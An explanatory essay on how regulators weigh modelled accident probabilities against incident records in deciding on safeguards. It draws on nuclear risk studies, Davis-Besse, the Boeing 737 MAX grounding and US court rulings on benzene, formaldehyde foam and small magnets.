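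A regulator who had only the managers' estimate would have had no reason to impose any requirement. Before the accident, a clean record of nine flights could not have shown that the estimate was wrong either. The disagreement between managers and engineers was a useful warning, and a regulator could have discovered it simply by asking both groups.

### What the trees leave out

Some accidents are missing from the trees because nobody has thought of them. In a later study of five American plants, the NRC listed kinds of failure that analysts had recognised poorly or not at all in 1975, including leaks through the seals of the reactor's main coolant pumps. Experience had also revealed new ways to rescue a plant in trouble, so not all the omissions had made the risk look lower than it was. The agency nonetheless advised caution about any core damage frequency below one in 100,000 per reactor-year,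 because the analysis might have missed some events. The invented reactor's frequency of two in a million is well below that threshold.

Software is hard to represent in a fault tree. A pump wears out, and the failures of similar pumps in other plants are a fair guide to how it will fail in this one. A program instead fails whenever it receives an input that its programmers handled wrongly, so two backup computers running the same program will fail together on that input. Such errors can stay hidden for a long time. One went unnoticed for nine years in a search routine in the standard libraries of the programming language Java, because it appeared only when the program searched a very large list.

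Testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that a safety-critical program may need. If a regulator allows one dangerous failure in a billion hours of operation, the rule of three requires the manufacturer to run the program for three billion hours without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it meets the limit. That would take one machine about 340,000 years, or a thousand machines about 340. If the manufacturer corrects an error along the way, the corrected program is strictly a different one, and the count starts again. An analyst who enters "one in a billion" for the software in a fault tree is therefore trusting that somebody wrote it carefully enough. Touzet and colleagues propose adapting fault trees to advanced AI, whose developers have no complete blueprint of the system.

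### When the model itself is wrong

Even with a complete tree and good data, the calculated probability depends on the analysis being sound. Physicists have argued that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, will not create a black hole that destroys the Earth. One of them put the probability below $10^{-40}$, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance of a mistake somewhere in the physics or the arithmetic is small, but it is far greater than $10^{-40}$, as it would be for any human argument.

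Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. An expert's report supplies $p$, the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let $e$ be the chance that the argument is flawed, and $r$ the probability of catastrophe if it is. What a decision-maker needs is the average of $p$ and $r$, weighted by how likely each case is:

$P = (1 - e)\,p + e\,r$

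Suppose a report gives one in a billion. The reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is. Then

$P = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$

The resulting probability of failure is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

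One chance in 1,000 probably understates the risk that the expert is wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A published paper is only a rough stand-in for a safety assessment, which may be checked more or much less. They also suggest estimating the chance of a flaw in three parts: whether the underlying theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly, and whether the calculation is correct. An analyst who is 99% sure of each part is only about 97% sure of the whole.

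When an estimate is as low as one in a billion, almost any correction for a flaw in the argument behind it will be upwards, because there is hardly any room below it. With a middling estimate, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true probability is lower. Adding a second, independent argument makes it less likely that both are flawed, but does not rule it out.

A possible flaw in the analysis matters more when the estimated probability is lower. The Reactor Safety Study put the frequency of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, and that of its worst accident, with 3,300 early deaths, at about one in a billion. If there were a 1% chance that the analysis was badly flawed, and the true frequencies in that case were one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, the core-melt estimate would rise by only a fifth, but the estimate for the worst accident would rise a hundredfold. A case based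 on modelled risk is therefore weakest for the largest and rarest disasters, where regulators would most like to rely on it.

The formula gives a regulator good reason to distrust a reassuring figure of one in a billion, but cannot supply a reliable replacement. Nobody can measure $r$, the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, so someone who wants a large answer can get one by choosing a large value for $r$.

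### Prediction or ranking?

Some engineers would keep modelled probabilities of failure out of safety decisions altogether. Miller worked with such models for ten years before giving them up. In *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP* (2019), he calls a figure for the chance of an explosion at one particular chemical plant guesswork, because nobody can check it. (ALARP is the British principle that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable".) A statistic about road deaths, by contrast, describes many events and can be checked against next year's deaths. Miller accepts that rough estimates may be good enough for an investor, but says they are not good enough to prove that a company has met its legal duties.

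Miller's strongest evidence is that most recorded leaks on oil and gas plants are small ones from worn seals and loose gaskets, whereas disasters usually begin with large releases that have other causes. Large releases are so rare that analysts estimate their frequency by fitting a curve to leaks of all sizes and reading the value at its end. This in effect assumes a fixed ratio of small leaks to large ones, as in the accident triangle. Miller compares it to predicting cancer rates from data on the common cold.

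Such data can also lead designers to the wrong safeguard. The models treat every flange, a bolted joint between pipes, as a possible leak source, so some companies have welded their pipes together to lower the calculated risk. Miller thinks this makes a plant more dangerous, because workers need flanges to isolate and maintain equipment. He would replace the calculation with a written argument about each hazard, its causes and its controls, and reports that this has always worked for him and saved money. This is one consultant's account of his own practice, and it is as easy to overlook a scenario in a written argument as in a fault tree.

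Defenders of the models reply that a regulator cannot avoid deciding, because leaving a plant unchanged is also a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people who cannot avoid a choice must work with whatever rough and contested probabilities they have. Defenders also claim, more modestly, that the models are useful for ranking accident sequences even if the total is wrong. Rasmussen's team found that a problem with a check valve, which should let water flow only one way, was the largest contributor to the core-melt probability of one of the two reactors it studied. By 1978 the plants with that problem had dealt with it. The benefit did not depend on whether the total was one in 20,000 or one in 2,000. This view prevailed at the NRC after Three Mile Island, and by 1982 the agency's chairman was describing the method as important to licensing reviews and regulatory requirements.

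Miller doubts even the ranking of risks. If one risk is $5 \pm 1$ and another is $4 \pm 1$, the difference could be anything from 3 to $-1$, so the second may be larger. That is true when the errors are independent. When both figures share an error, for instance because both are ten times too high, the difference is also ten times too high, which ruins a cost-benefit comparison but doesn't change the ranking.

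A ranking of two safeguards can hold even when the estimate of shared causes of failure is badly wrong. Suppose the owner of the invented reactor could add either a third identical generator or a steam-driven pump that needs no electricity and shares no causes of failure with the generators. The pump is unreliable and fails one time in ten. If one generator failure in ten disables all the generators, the pump makes a loss of cooling after a grid failure 90% less likely, while the extra generator makes it 7% less likely. The pump remains the better choice unless fewer than about one generator failure in 1,000 has a shared cause, so an analyst could be wrong about that fraction by a factor of nearly 100 and still recommend the right safeguard. However, the core damage frequency varies almost sixfold over the same range, so a regulator may still be unable to tell whether the plant needs another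 safeguard at all.

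## How can incidents and a model be used together?

A model of a reactor and the operating record of real reactors are both evidence about the true frequency of accidents. An analyst can start from the model's estimate and revise it as operating experience accumulates.

### Revising an estimate after an accident

The usual method is Bayesian updating. Before looking at the new record, the analyst sets a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible accident rate. When accidents follow the Poisson distribution, analysts often choose a gamma distribution as the prior because its two parameters are easy to interpret as a count of events, $a$, and an amount of exposure, $b$. The prior has a mean of $a/b$ and carries roughly the weight of a real record of $a$ accidents in $b$ reactor-years.

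For an accident rate $\lambda$, the prior is proportional to $\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$. The probability of then seeing $x$ accidents in $T$ more reactor-years is proportional to $\lambda^{x}e^{-T\lambda}$. Multiplying the two, as Bayes' theorem requires, gives

$\lambda^{a+x-1}e^{-(b+T)\lambda}$

This is another gamma distribution, so the analyst only has to add the new accidents to $a$ and the new exposure to $b$. The mean changes like this:

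$\dfrac{a}{b} \;\rightarrow\; \dfrac{a+x}{b+T}$

Suppose a risk assessment supports a prior equivalent to 0.5 accidents in 5,000 reactor-years, which is a mean of 1 per 10,000. Half an accident means that the evidence is thinner than a record with one real accident in it. The reactors then run for 2,000 reactor-years and have one accident. The new mean is 1.5 divided by 7,000, or about 2.1 per 10,000 reactor-years. The new record alone would have given 5 per 10,000.

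The accident mainly rules out very low rates. Before it, the analyst was 90% confident that the rate was between 0.004 and 3.8 per 10,000 reactor-years. After it, the 90% range was 0.25 to 5.6, so the lower bound rose more than sixtyfold and the upper bound by less than half.

How far one accident moves the estimate depends on the weight of the prior. All four priors below have a mean of 1 accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

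| Prior worth | Mean after 2,000 reactor-years with one accident | Mean after 2,000 reactor-years with none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 accidents in 500 reactor-years | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 in 5,000 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 5 in 50,000 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| 50 in 500,000 | 1.02 | 0.996 |

The dispute over the Reactor Safety Study was partly about how much weight to give its estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years. A prior equivalent to 1.5 melts in 30,000 reactor-years has the same mean as that estimate and about the same spread. Adding Three Mile Island, one melt in 659 reactor-years, raises the estimate to about one in 12,000. If the study understated its uncertainty, as Lewis and colleagues thought, and the prior is given only a tenth of that weight, the same accident raises the estimate to about one in 3,200.

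If a prior estimate is given enough weight, almost any disaster will change it only slightly. Suppose NASA's managers had given their estimate of the shuttle's risk as much weight as a record of one loss in 100,000 flights. Losing Challenger on its tenth flight would then have raised the estimate only to about one in 50,000. They would have done better to keep some belief in the engineers' estimate of one in 100. Even someone who had been 99% sure of the managers' figure, and had given the engineers' figure the other 1%, should have been about 90% sure of the engineers' figure after the loss, because the loss was nearly a thousand times more probable if the engineers were right.

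An analyst should therefore fix the prior before an accident and make it broad enough to allow for rival estimates. An analyst who chooses it afterwards can get nearly any answer in the table. The formula also treats old and new reactor-years alike, so if owners repair the fault that caused the accident, the remaining risk is lower than the updated figure. A regulator who uses that figure to justify a further requirement will then overstate the requirement's benefit.

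### The Accident Sequence Precursor programme

Core melts are so rare that if analysts updated the estimate only after one occurred, it would change only once in a generation. Lewis and colleagues had urged the NRC to analyse real events that stopped short of an accident in the same way that the Reactor Safety Study had analysed hypothetical ones. The agency set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to do this in the summer of 1979, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

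NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the program's steps. Plant owners have to report certain events to the agency, and a contractor screens out about 85% of the reports. For the rest, an analyst may need a computer model of the particular plant, built from event trees and fault trees. The analyst gives whatever failed in the real event a failure probability of 1. Equipment that worked keeps its ordinary probability of failure, since it might have failed on another day. The analyst also considers what the crew could have done to recover and calculates how likely the event was to end in core damage. A second analyst checks the result, and if the event is a precursor, the plant's owner has 30 days to comment.

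The invented reactor with two diesel generators can show the arithmetic. Suppose the grid fails and generator A does not start, but generator B does, and the plant is never in trouble. The analyst sets the grid and generator A to "failed". If one generator failure in ten has a shared cause, the chance that B fails when A has failed is about 0.11. The operators then run out of time on one occasion in ten, so the conditional probability of core damage is

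$0.11 \times 0.1 = 0.011$

or about one in 90. A count of accidents would have recorded nothing.

Sometimes equipment is broken but the plant happens not to need it. Suppose generator A is broken for three months, for a reason that could not affect B. The chance of a grid failure in that time is about 0.025, so the probability of core damage is $0.025 \times 0.01 \times 0.1$, or 25 in a million. With both generators working, it would have been about 3 in a million over the same period. In such cases the NRC uses the increase in probability, here about 22 in a million.

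An event generally counts as a precursor if its conditional probability of core damage, or the increase in that probability, is at least one in a million, though the threshold is higher for some events that trip the reactor. At one in 10,000 or more, it is an "important" precursor. At one in 1,000 or more, it is a "significant" precursor, and the NRC reports it to Congress. The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry has one of the highest scores, with the NRC's analysts giving it a 40% chance of ending in core damage.

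These probabilities let a regulator weight incidents instead of just counting them. American reactors had 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, but two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Removing two precursors from the 74 could therefore eliminate most of the risk or hardly any, depending on which two they were.

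The American offshore oil regulator had not done this kind of analysis before the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010. It estimated the probability of spills from past spills, all of which were far smaller. Its modelling put the largest spill at 26,000 barrels over the 40-year life of a group of leases that included the well, but the well released almost 5 million. Writers in Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, proposed that drilling companies record every safeguard failure so that engineers could calculate how close each one had come to causing a blowout.

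### The reactor lid at Davis-Besse

The latest event on the NRC's 2024 list of significant precursors was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's auditors, describes how the agency handled it. The reactor sat in a steel vessel, and metal tubes ran through the vessel's six-inch-thick lid. After cracks appeared in similar tubes at another plant in 2001, the NRC asked owners to inspect theirs by the end of the year or explain why it was safe to wait. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until March 2002, when it had to stop the reactor for refuelling anyway. The six other reactors by the same manufacturer all had cracked and leaking tubes. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, then dropped it when FirstEnergy offered to stop in mid-February.

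The NRC had a risk estimate to guide it, which put the chance that a tube would break loose and start a leak at one in 50 per year, and the chance that such a leak would damage the core at one in 370. Multiplying these gave an added risk of core damage of about one in 18,500 per year. The estimate did not account for corrosion. The coolant contained boric acid, and the NRC's staff apparently assumed that any leaking coolant would turn to steam and leave harmless compounds behind. The agency's own inspectors had seen acid deposits on the lid but did not realise what they could mean.

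In March 2002, while the reactor was shut down, FirstEnergy found a pineapple-sized hole in its lid. Acid had eaten through the carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had begun to bulge and crack. Later that year the company found two more faults. After a leak, debris could have blocked the sump that supplies water to the emergency systems, and it could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

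NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) worked out the risk over the year before the discovery. The analysts raised the frequency of a large leak from 5 in a million per year to 0.03. They set the high-pressure pumps to certain failure after a small or medium leak. For the chance of a blocked sump after a large leak they used 0.2, where the standard plant model had one in 20,000, and they gave the operators a 20% chance of recovering from it. The most important sequence therefore had a probability of about

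$0.03 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 \approx 0.005$

With the other sequences included, the added probability of core damage over the year was 0.006, or about one in 170. That is more than 100 times the estimate the NRC had used in 2001.

Most of this risk came from the combination of faults. With the other parts at their usual reliability, the corroded lid alone would have added about 6 in 10,000, the sump about 1 in a million, and the pumps about 3 in a million. Together the three faults added about ten times the sum of their separate risks, because a blocked sump matters only after a leak, and the corrosion had made a large leak thousands of times more likely. A regulator who assessed each fault separately would have missed this interaction.

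The figure of 0.006 is uncertain. When the analysts varied their assumptions about the lid, the sump and the pumps within realistic limits, the estimate ranged from about 0.002 to 0.03. That whole range is above the threshold of one in 1,000, so the classification is much more certain than the exact figure.

The programme could not have prevented the near miss, because the analysts could start only after FirstEnergy found the hole, and they finished almost three years later. Their method is better suited to deciding what other plants should do. The NRC required owners of similar reactors to examine their lids more thoroughly before the final figure was ready.

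A better estimate in 2001 might not have changed the decision either. GAO found that the NRC's existing estimate was already above the level of risk the agency generally accepts. The NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown, but it could get that proof only by shutting the plant down. GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for such decisions, and the NRC disagreed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

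The FAA was in a similar position with the Boeing 737 MAX. In October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Suspicion fell on MCAS, new flight control software that could push the aircraft's nose down. The FAA responded on 7 November with a directive to airlines that told pilots how to react if MCAS activated by mistake, FlightGlobal reported.

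About a month after the first Boeing 737 Max crash, the FAA ran a risk calculation that it uses for airliners already in service (Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019)). The result was 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years, in an expected fleet of 4,800, if Boeing did not fix the problem (Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019)). The FAA let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on a fix.

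In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later. That December the FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, defended the earlier decision before a House committee, saying the agency had believed the directive was enough (AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019)). Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said he knew of no other airliner with such a forecast.

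The calculation was probably too optimistic. It forecast 15.4 accidents over 45 years, or about one every three years if they were spread evenly. Even with all 4,800 aircraft in service, that rate gives only a 13% chance of another crash in the five months after the first. Boeing had delivered a small part of the fleet by then, and with a tenth of it in service, the chance falls to about 1.4%. One crash cannot prove the forecast wrong, but one this unlikely is a good reason to doubt it.

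The most doubtful assumption was about the pilots. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA concluded that 99 crews out of 100 could follow the directive and react successfully within ten seconds. If the forecast was the number of malfunctions multiplied by the share of crews who fail, it implies about 1,500 malfunctions over the life of the fleet. If ten crews in 100 failed instead of one, the same calculation would give 154 fatal accidents.

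By the time of the grounding, the accident record alone made a strong case. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* cites unofficial estimates of about two catastrophic accidents per million flights, compared with one fatal crash per 10 million for the previous 737 model. Two accidents in a million flights are compatible with a true rate as low as 0.24 per million, but that is still more than twice the older model's rate. (Stopping the count just after a crash makes the MAX look somewhat worse than it should.)

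The total of 15.4 was a poor guide to the FAA's decision, because nobody intended to leave the fault in place for 45 years. The agency needed to know the risk over the months until Boeing had a fix. If the fix took ten months and a tenth of the fleet was in service, the FAA's forecast would imply about a 3% chance of another fatal crash in that time. If ten crews in 100 failed to cope with the fault, the chance would be about 25%.

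A regulator could accept the calculation and still reasonably refuse a 3% chance of losing an airliner full of passengers. The FAA had another reason for caution, because a crew had just lost control of an aircraft with this fault and the agency was relying on almost every later crew to do better. It could have lifted a grounding once Boeing fixed the software. A more realistic assumption about pilots might have led the FAA to ground the aircraft in December, but so might a lower tolerance for risk, even under the original assumption.

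### When nobody has a credible probability

Sometimes the record is too short to update anything and nobody can defend a prior. A regulator can then work backwards and ask how likely the accident would have to be for the safeguard to be worth its cost. If a safeguard costs $C$ a year and removes a fraction $r$ of the probability of a loss $L$, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the annual probability of the loss is above

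$p^* = \dfrac{C}{rL}$

Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of an accident that would cost $50 billion. The break-even probability is $100 million divided by $25 billion (half the cost of the accident), which is 0.4% a year, or one in 250. The safeguard pays for itself if the chance of the accident without it is higher than that.

The regulator now only has to judge whether the probability is above or below 0.4%, rather than estimate it. This is easiest when the threshold is very high or very low. If the safeguard cost 1 million dollars a year, the break-even probability would be one in 25,000, and opponents would have to argue that the accident was rarer than that. If it cost 10 billion dollars a year, the break-even probability would be 40%, and supporters would have to explain why such accidents weren't already happening every few years.

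A threshold of 0.4% is harder to use. By the rule of three, it would take 750 years without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the probability was below it. The threshold also depends on estimates that may be at least as uncertain as the missing probability. If the safeguard removes only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the threshold rises from 0.4% to 2%. The 50 billion dollars may include deaths, and somebody has to put a monetary value on them. Even clearly passing the test shows only that a safeguard is better than doing nothing, and another one might achieve the same reduction at half the price.

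The method also can't settle a disagreement between experts whose estimates fall on either side of the threshold. Suppose half of them put the annual probability at 0.01% and half at 1%. The safeguard is not worth its cost at the geometric mean of 0.1%, the kind of average the Reactor Safety Study used for control rods, but it is at the ordinary average of about 0.5%. The ordinary average is the right one for expected costs if both groups are equally credible, but nearly all of it comes from the more pessimistic group. The safeguard is worth its cost if the regulator gives that group at least a 39% chance of being right, and the break-even calculation can't show whether that much confidence is justified.

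## What evidence does the law demand before a safeguard is required?

In 2008 the US Congress made an industry safety standard for toys compulsory, including its ban on small, powerful magnets in most toys for children under 14. In 2014 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for household goods, applied the same limits to magnet sets sold to adults. A federal appeals court threw out the agency's rule. Judge Ebel (2016), in *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, objected only to the agency's evidence for the limits.

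Congress had not needed such evidence. An American legislature may require a safeguard because of past accidents, a calculated risk or public alarm, and the courts will uphold an ordinary safety statute if they can think of any rational basis for it. They look more closely at statutes that restrict speech or other constitutional rights. Legislators who pass AI statutes start with the same freedom. But an agency has only the powers that a statute gives it. The statute usually sets a test for using those powers, and companies can sue if they think the agency has failed it.

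### A significant risk

Benzene, an industrial chemical, causes leukaemia in workers who breathe enough of it. In the late 1970s OSHA lowered the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The evidence of harm at 10 parts per million was "sketchy at best", according to Environmental Law Reporter's digest of the case, *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980). OSHA relied instead on a general policy for substances that cause cancer, which left industry to prove that some level of exposure was safe.

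The U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on benzene exposure in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually known as the Benzene case. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that OSHA had the burden of proving that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million more likely than not presented a significant risk to health, and that it had not even tried to do so.

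Stevens illustrated "significant" with two extremes. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well call the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2% benzene in it killed one person in 1,000. He left the agency to decide where to draw the line between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million.

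OSHA therefore has to be more than 50% confident that the chance of death is high enough to matter, but it doesn't have to show that any particular worker will probably die. Suppose scientists think there is a 20% chance that a chemical kills one worker in 100 and an 80% chance that it is harmless. The expected risk is one in 500, twice Stevens's example of a significant risk. But on a literal reading of this test, OSHA could not act, because the chemical is probably harmless.

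An agency can rarely meet this test by counting deaths. By the rule of three, it would have to follow 3,000 workers for their whole careers and find no cases to rule out a risk of one in 1,000. Since some people get leukaemia anyway, detecting a risk of that size would take a much larger group. The practical alternative is to study workers with high exposures and calculate the risk at lower ones. Stevens allowed this, saying that OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. The Benzene test therefore favours a modelled case, at least for harms that appear slowly and have other causes.

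### Rats and complaints

Three years later another court made such models harder to defend. Builders had put a foam containing formaldehyde into the walls of more than 500,000 American homes since 1976, and the CPSC had received more than 600 complaints of illness. In April 1982 it banned the foam in homes and schools. Environmental Law Reporter's *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983) notes that the agency had tests showing more formaldehyde in homes with the foam than in others. The agency also had an experiment in which rats breathed formaldehyde for up to two years. After 18 months, 20% of the rats had nasal cancer, according to CPSC's *Formaldehyde Study From National Academy Of Sciences*.

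The agency applied a mathematical model to the rat data and estimated an added cancer risk to people of "up to 51 in a million", or about one in 20,000, which falls in the wide gap between Stevens's two examples. In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit rejected the estimate. The judges thought that one rat study was too small to support such a precise figure, and that "up to" gave them nothing to review. If three people lived in each insulated home, the estimate allowed for anywhere from zero to 77 extra cancers.

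They also rejected the measurements from homes, because many of the owners had complained. People complain when their eyes sting, so their homes probably had more formaldehyde than most. Complaints had come from about one insulated home in 800, so measurements in those homes were weak evidence of the levels in the rest.

The objection to the sample of homes seems fair, because the CPSC could have tested a random sample at modest cost. The objection to the rat data is harder to meet, because cancer can take decades to appear and most of the foam was less than six years old. Better data on people did not exist and would not for a long time, so if a court requires a precise estimate from human experience, the regulator has to wait until people develop cancer.

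The CPSC said the court had made significant factual and legal errors and asked it to rehear the case. The ban stayed in force until the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, decided not to appeal. He told the agency that his decision did not mean he disagreed with the merit of the ban, according to CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted*.

### Reasons, whatever the evidence

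In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed NHTSA's decision to revoke a requirement that carmakers install either airbags or automatic seat belts. NHTSA had revoked it because most carmakers planned to install belts that passengers could easily detach and leave detached. The Court held that NHTSA had not explained why it didn't require airbags instead.

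Under State Farm, an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how they support its choice. It cannot merely cite uncertainty, and courts may not supply a reason the agency did not give. The test gives no preference to incidents or models. It applies both to adding a safeguard and to removing one, so an agency that wants to repeal a requirement must explain why its doubts about whether the requirement works justify repeal.

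### The small magnets

Magnet sets went on sale in the United States around 2009. A typical set had 100 to 200 balls, each about five millimetres across, which people arranged into shapes on their desks. If a child swallows two of them, they can clamp together through the walls of the gut and cut off its blood supply. In 2012 the CPSC persuaded ten of the thirteen leading distributors to stop selling the sets. It issued a rule in October 2014, which took effect the following April. The rule required any magnet small enough to swallow to score 50 or less on an index of magnetic strength, while the magnets in these sets scored 400 to 500.

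The statute behind the rule requires the CPSC to show that a safety standard is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury, and that its benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs. The agency estimated that the rule would prevent about 900 injuries a year, a benefit it valued at $28.6 million. It put the cost at $6 million a year, plus an unknown loss to people who found the magnets useful.

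Ebel found fault with the CPSC's estimate of injuries. The agency had based it on 86 emergency-room reports, only nine of which definitely involved magnet sets. It had found the other 77 by searching for phrases such as "magnetic ball", and said only that they "possibly" involved the sets. Ebel replied that almost anything is possible, and that the true number of injuries could be anywhere from 90 to 900 a year.

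The CPSC might have answered this objection with a break-even calculation. If every report represents the same share of the benefit, the nine certain ones are worth about $3 million, half the rule's $6 million cost. The rule would break even if about nine of the 77 doubtful reports were also genuine, which seems likely given the search terms. But the agency did not make this argument, and under State Farm the judges could not make it for the agency.

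The other fault was that the injury data stopped in June 2012, just as most distributors were leaving the market. Sales then fell by more than 95%. Incidents reported directly to the CPSC dropped from 52 in 2012 to 13 in 2013 and 2 in 2014. Ebel asked why a new rule was necessary if enforcement of the toy standard was already working. The agency had said only that the earlier period best showed what the market would be like without its intervention.

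Judge Robert Bacharach, who dissented, found this answer sufficient. He had a point, because an agency that reduces injuries through informal pressure also prevents the new incidents that would justify a permanent requirement. However, emergency-room visits had fallen by only about a sixth by the end of 2013, far less than sales had. Either children were still finding old sets at home, or many of the "possible" cases had involved other magnets.

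Ebel also faulted the CPSC's account of what the public would lose. Physicists and teachers had written that they used the magnets for research and lessons, but the agency had not examined how common these uses were or whether anything else would work. In November 2016 the court cancelled the rule by two votes to one.

### What the later injuries prove

Magnet sets went back on sale, and injuries increased again. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Magnets* (2022) estimates emergency-room visits for swallowed magnets, excluding visits the agency could trace to products the rule does not cover.

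| Period | Visits a year |
|---|---|
| 2010–2013, before the rule | 2,300 |
| 2014–2016, rule announced and in force | 1,300 |
| 2017–2021, after the court cancelled it | 2,400 |

In *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn Saric*, the CPSC's chairman claimed that these figures remove "any doubt" that a safety rule is uniquely effective. In the CPSC's *New Safety Standard for Small Powerful Magnets*, a commissioner accused the judges of creating "an avoidable tragedy".

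The figures are good evidence that fewer children swallow magnets when shops stop selling them. Regression to the mean is a poor explanation because injuries rose again when the rule disappeared, though it might have explained a fall alone after a bad year. *Magnet Injuries in Children* found a similar pattern in a different source, calls to poison centres, with 418 cases a year in 2008–2011, 281 in 2012–2017, and 1,249 in 2018–2019, after the sets had come back. Those counts cover magnets lodged anywhere in the body, not just swallowed ones. The BMJ Group (2025) reported that a review of studies from several countries also linked removal from sale to fewer injuries.

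The size of the effect is much less certain. The CPSC's figures come from a sample of hospitals. If the samples for the different periods are independent, the rise after 2016 could be anywhere from about 200 to 2,000 visits a year. In three quarters of the estimated magnet cases, nobody recorded what product the magnet came from. The CPSC argued that most of these were magnet sets or similar products, partly because the total rose and fell with the rule. That inference is reasonable, but because it relies on the rise and fall, the same pattern cannot also be independent proof of the rule's effect on magnet sets.

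The CPSC's estimate of emergency visits for swallowed magnets more than doubled in a year, from 1,400 in 2016 to 2,900 in 2017. Opponents of the new rule point out that children have been swallowing more objects of all kinds. According to *2022 NEISS Data*, compiled by a party that sued over the rule, emergency visits for all swallowed or inhaled objects rose by 67% between 2003 and 2022. But such a gradual rise can explain only a little of the sudden increase in magnet cases.

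The rule's effect is harder to separate from that of the earlier pressure on distributors. The rule was in force for only about 20 months, and the CPSC counted 2014 as a rule year because companies expected the rule. Most of the fall in injuries may therefore be due to the informal campaign of 2012. The later rise is better evidence for a binding rule, because injuries increased after 2016 even though the agency kept recalling dangerous magnets. In 2012 the agency could negotiate with 13 leading distributors, but by 2018 there were 69 sellers on internet platforms, only nine of which were still selling magnet sets two years later.

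Ebel may still have been right about the evidence available in 2014, but his ruling produced the comparison that the CPSC had lacked. If the ruling caused the whole difference between the last two periods, it led to about 5,500 extra emergency visits over five years. Many of those children came to no harm, but in a study of 596 young people at 25 children's hospitals, 46% needed a procedure to remove the magnets or treat the damage, and about 10% had complications such as a perforated gut.

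The CPSC issued a new rule in 2022 that covers a wider range of products, including magnetic jewellery, and exempts magnets sold solely for education, research or professional use. In its main calculation, the agency counted only injuries it could clearly link to the products covered. There were more than 700 of these a year, costing society $51.8 million, while estimates of the rule's cost ranged from $2 million to $35 million. The agency counted injuries from unidentified magnets, which cost another $167.9 million, in a separate calculation. To pay for itself, the rule has to prevent about two thirds of the clearly linked harm at the highest estimate of its cost, and about 4% at the lowest.

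This time the court upheld the rule. The hobby companies argued that the fall and rise in injuries showed correlation, not causation. In *MagnetSafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Judge Moritz (2025) replied that the agency had used the trend only to explain why many unidentified magnets were probably the dangerous kind, and that its main calculation left those magnets out. The agency therefore won with a smaller count of injuries that was harder to dispute, although the trend was the most persuasive evidence of the rule's effect.

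The companies also called the cost estimates guesswork. Moritz noted that the CPSC had asked for better figures and nobody had supplied any. Her ruling gives companies a reason to share their data when a regulator asks, since they cannot easily object later that an estimate lacks data they did not provide.

### Reactors already in use

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls a new requirement for an existing reactor a backfit. The NRC may normally impose one only if a documented analysis shows that it would substantially increase the overall protection of the public and that the increase justifies the cost. The full text of this rule, 10 CFR 50.109, is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

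The NRC usually has to model the risk to pass this test. In the invented reactor with two diesel generators that share some causes of failure, adding the steam-driven pump would lower the core damage frequency by about 10 in a million per year. If a meltdown cost $50 billion, the pump would be worth $500,000 a year, or $10 million over 20 years (ignoring interest). The NRC could not justify a pump that cost $20 million. It might not be able to justify one that cost $5 million either, because the test also requires a "substantial" safety benefit, and a reduction of 10 in a million may not count as one. A later proposal to put filtered vents on reactors was subject to the same test.

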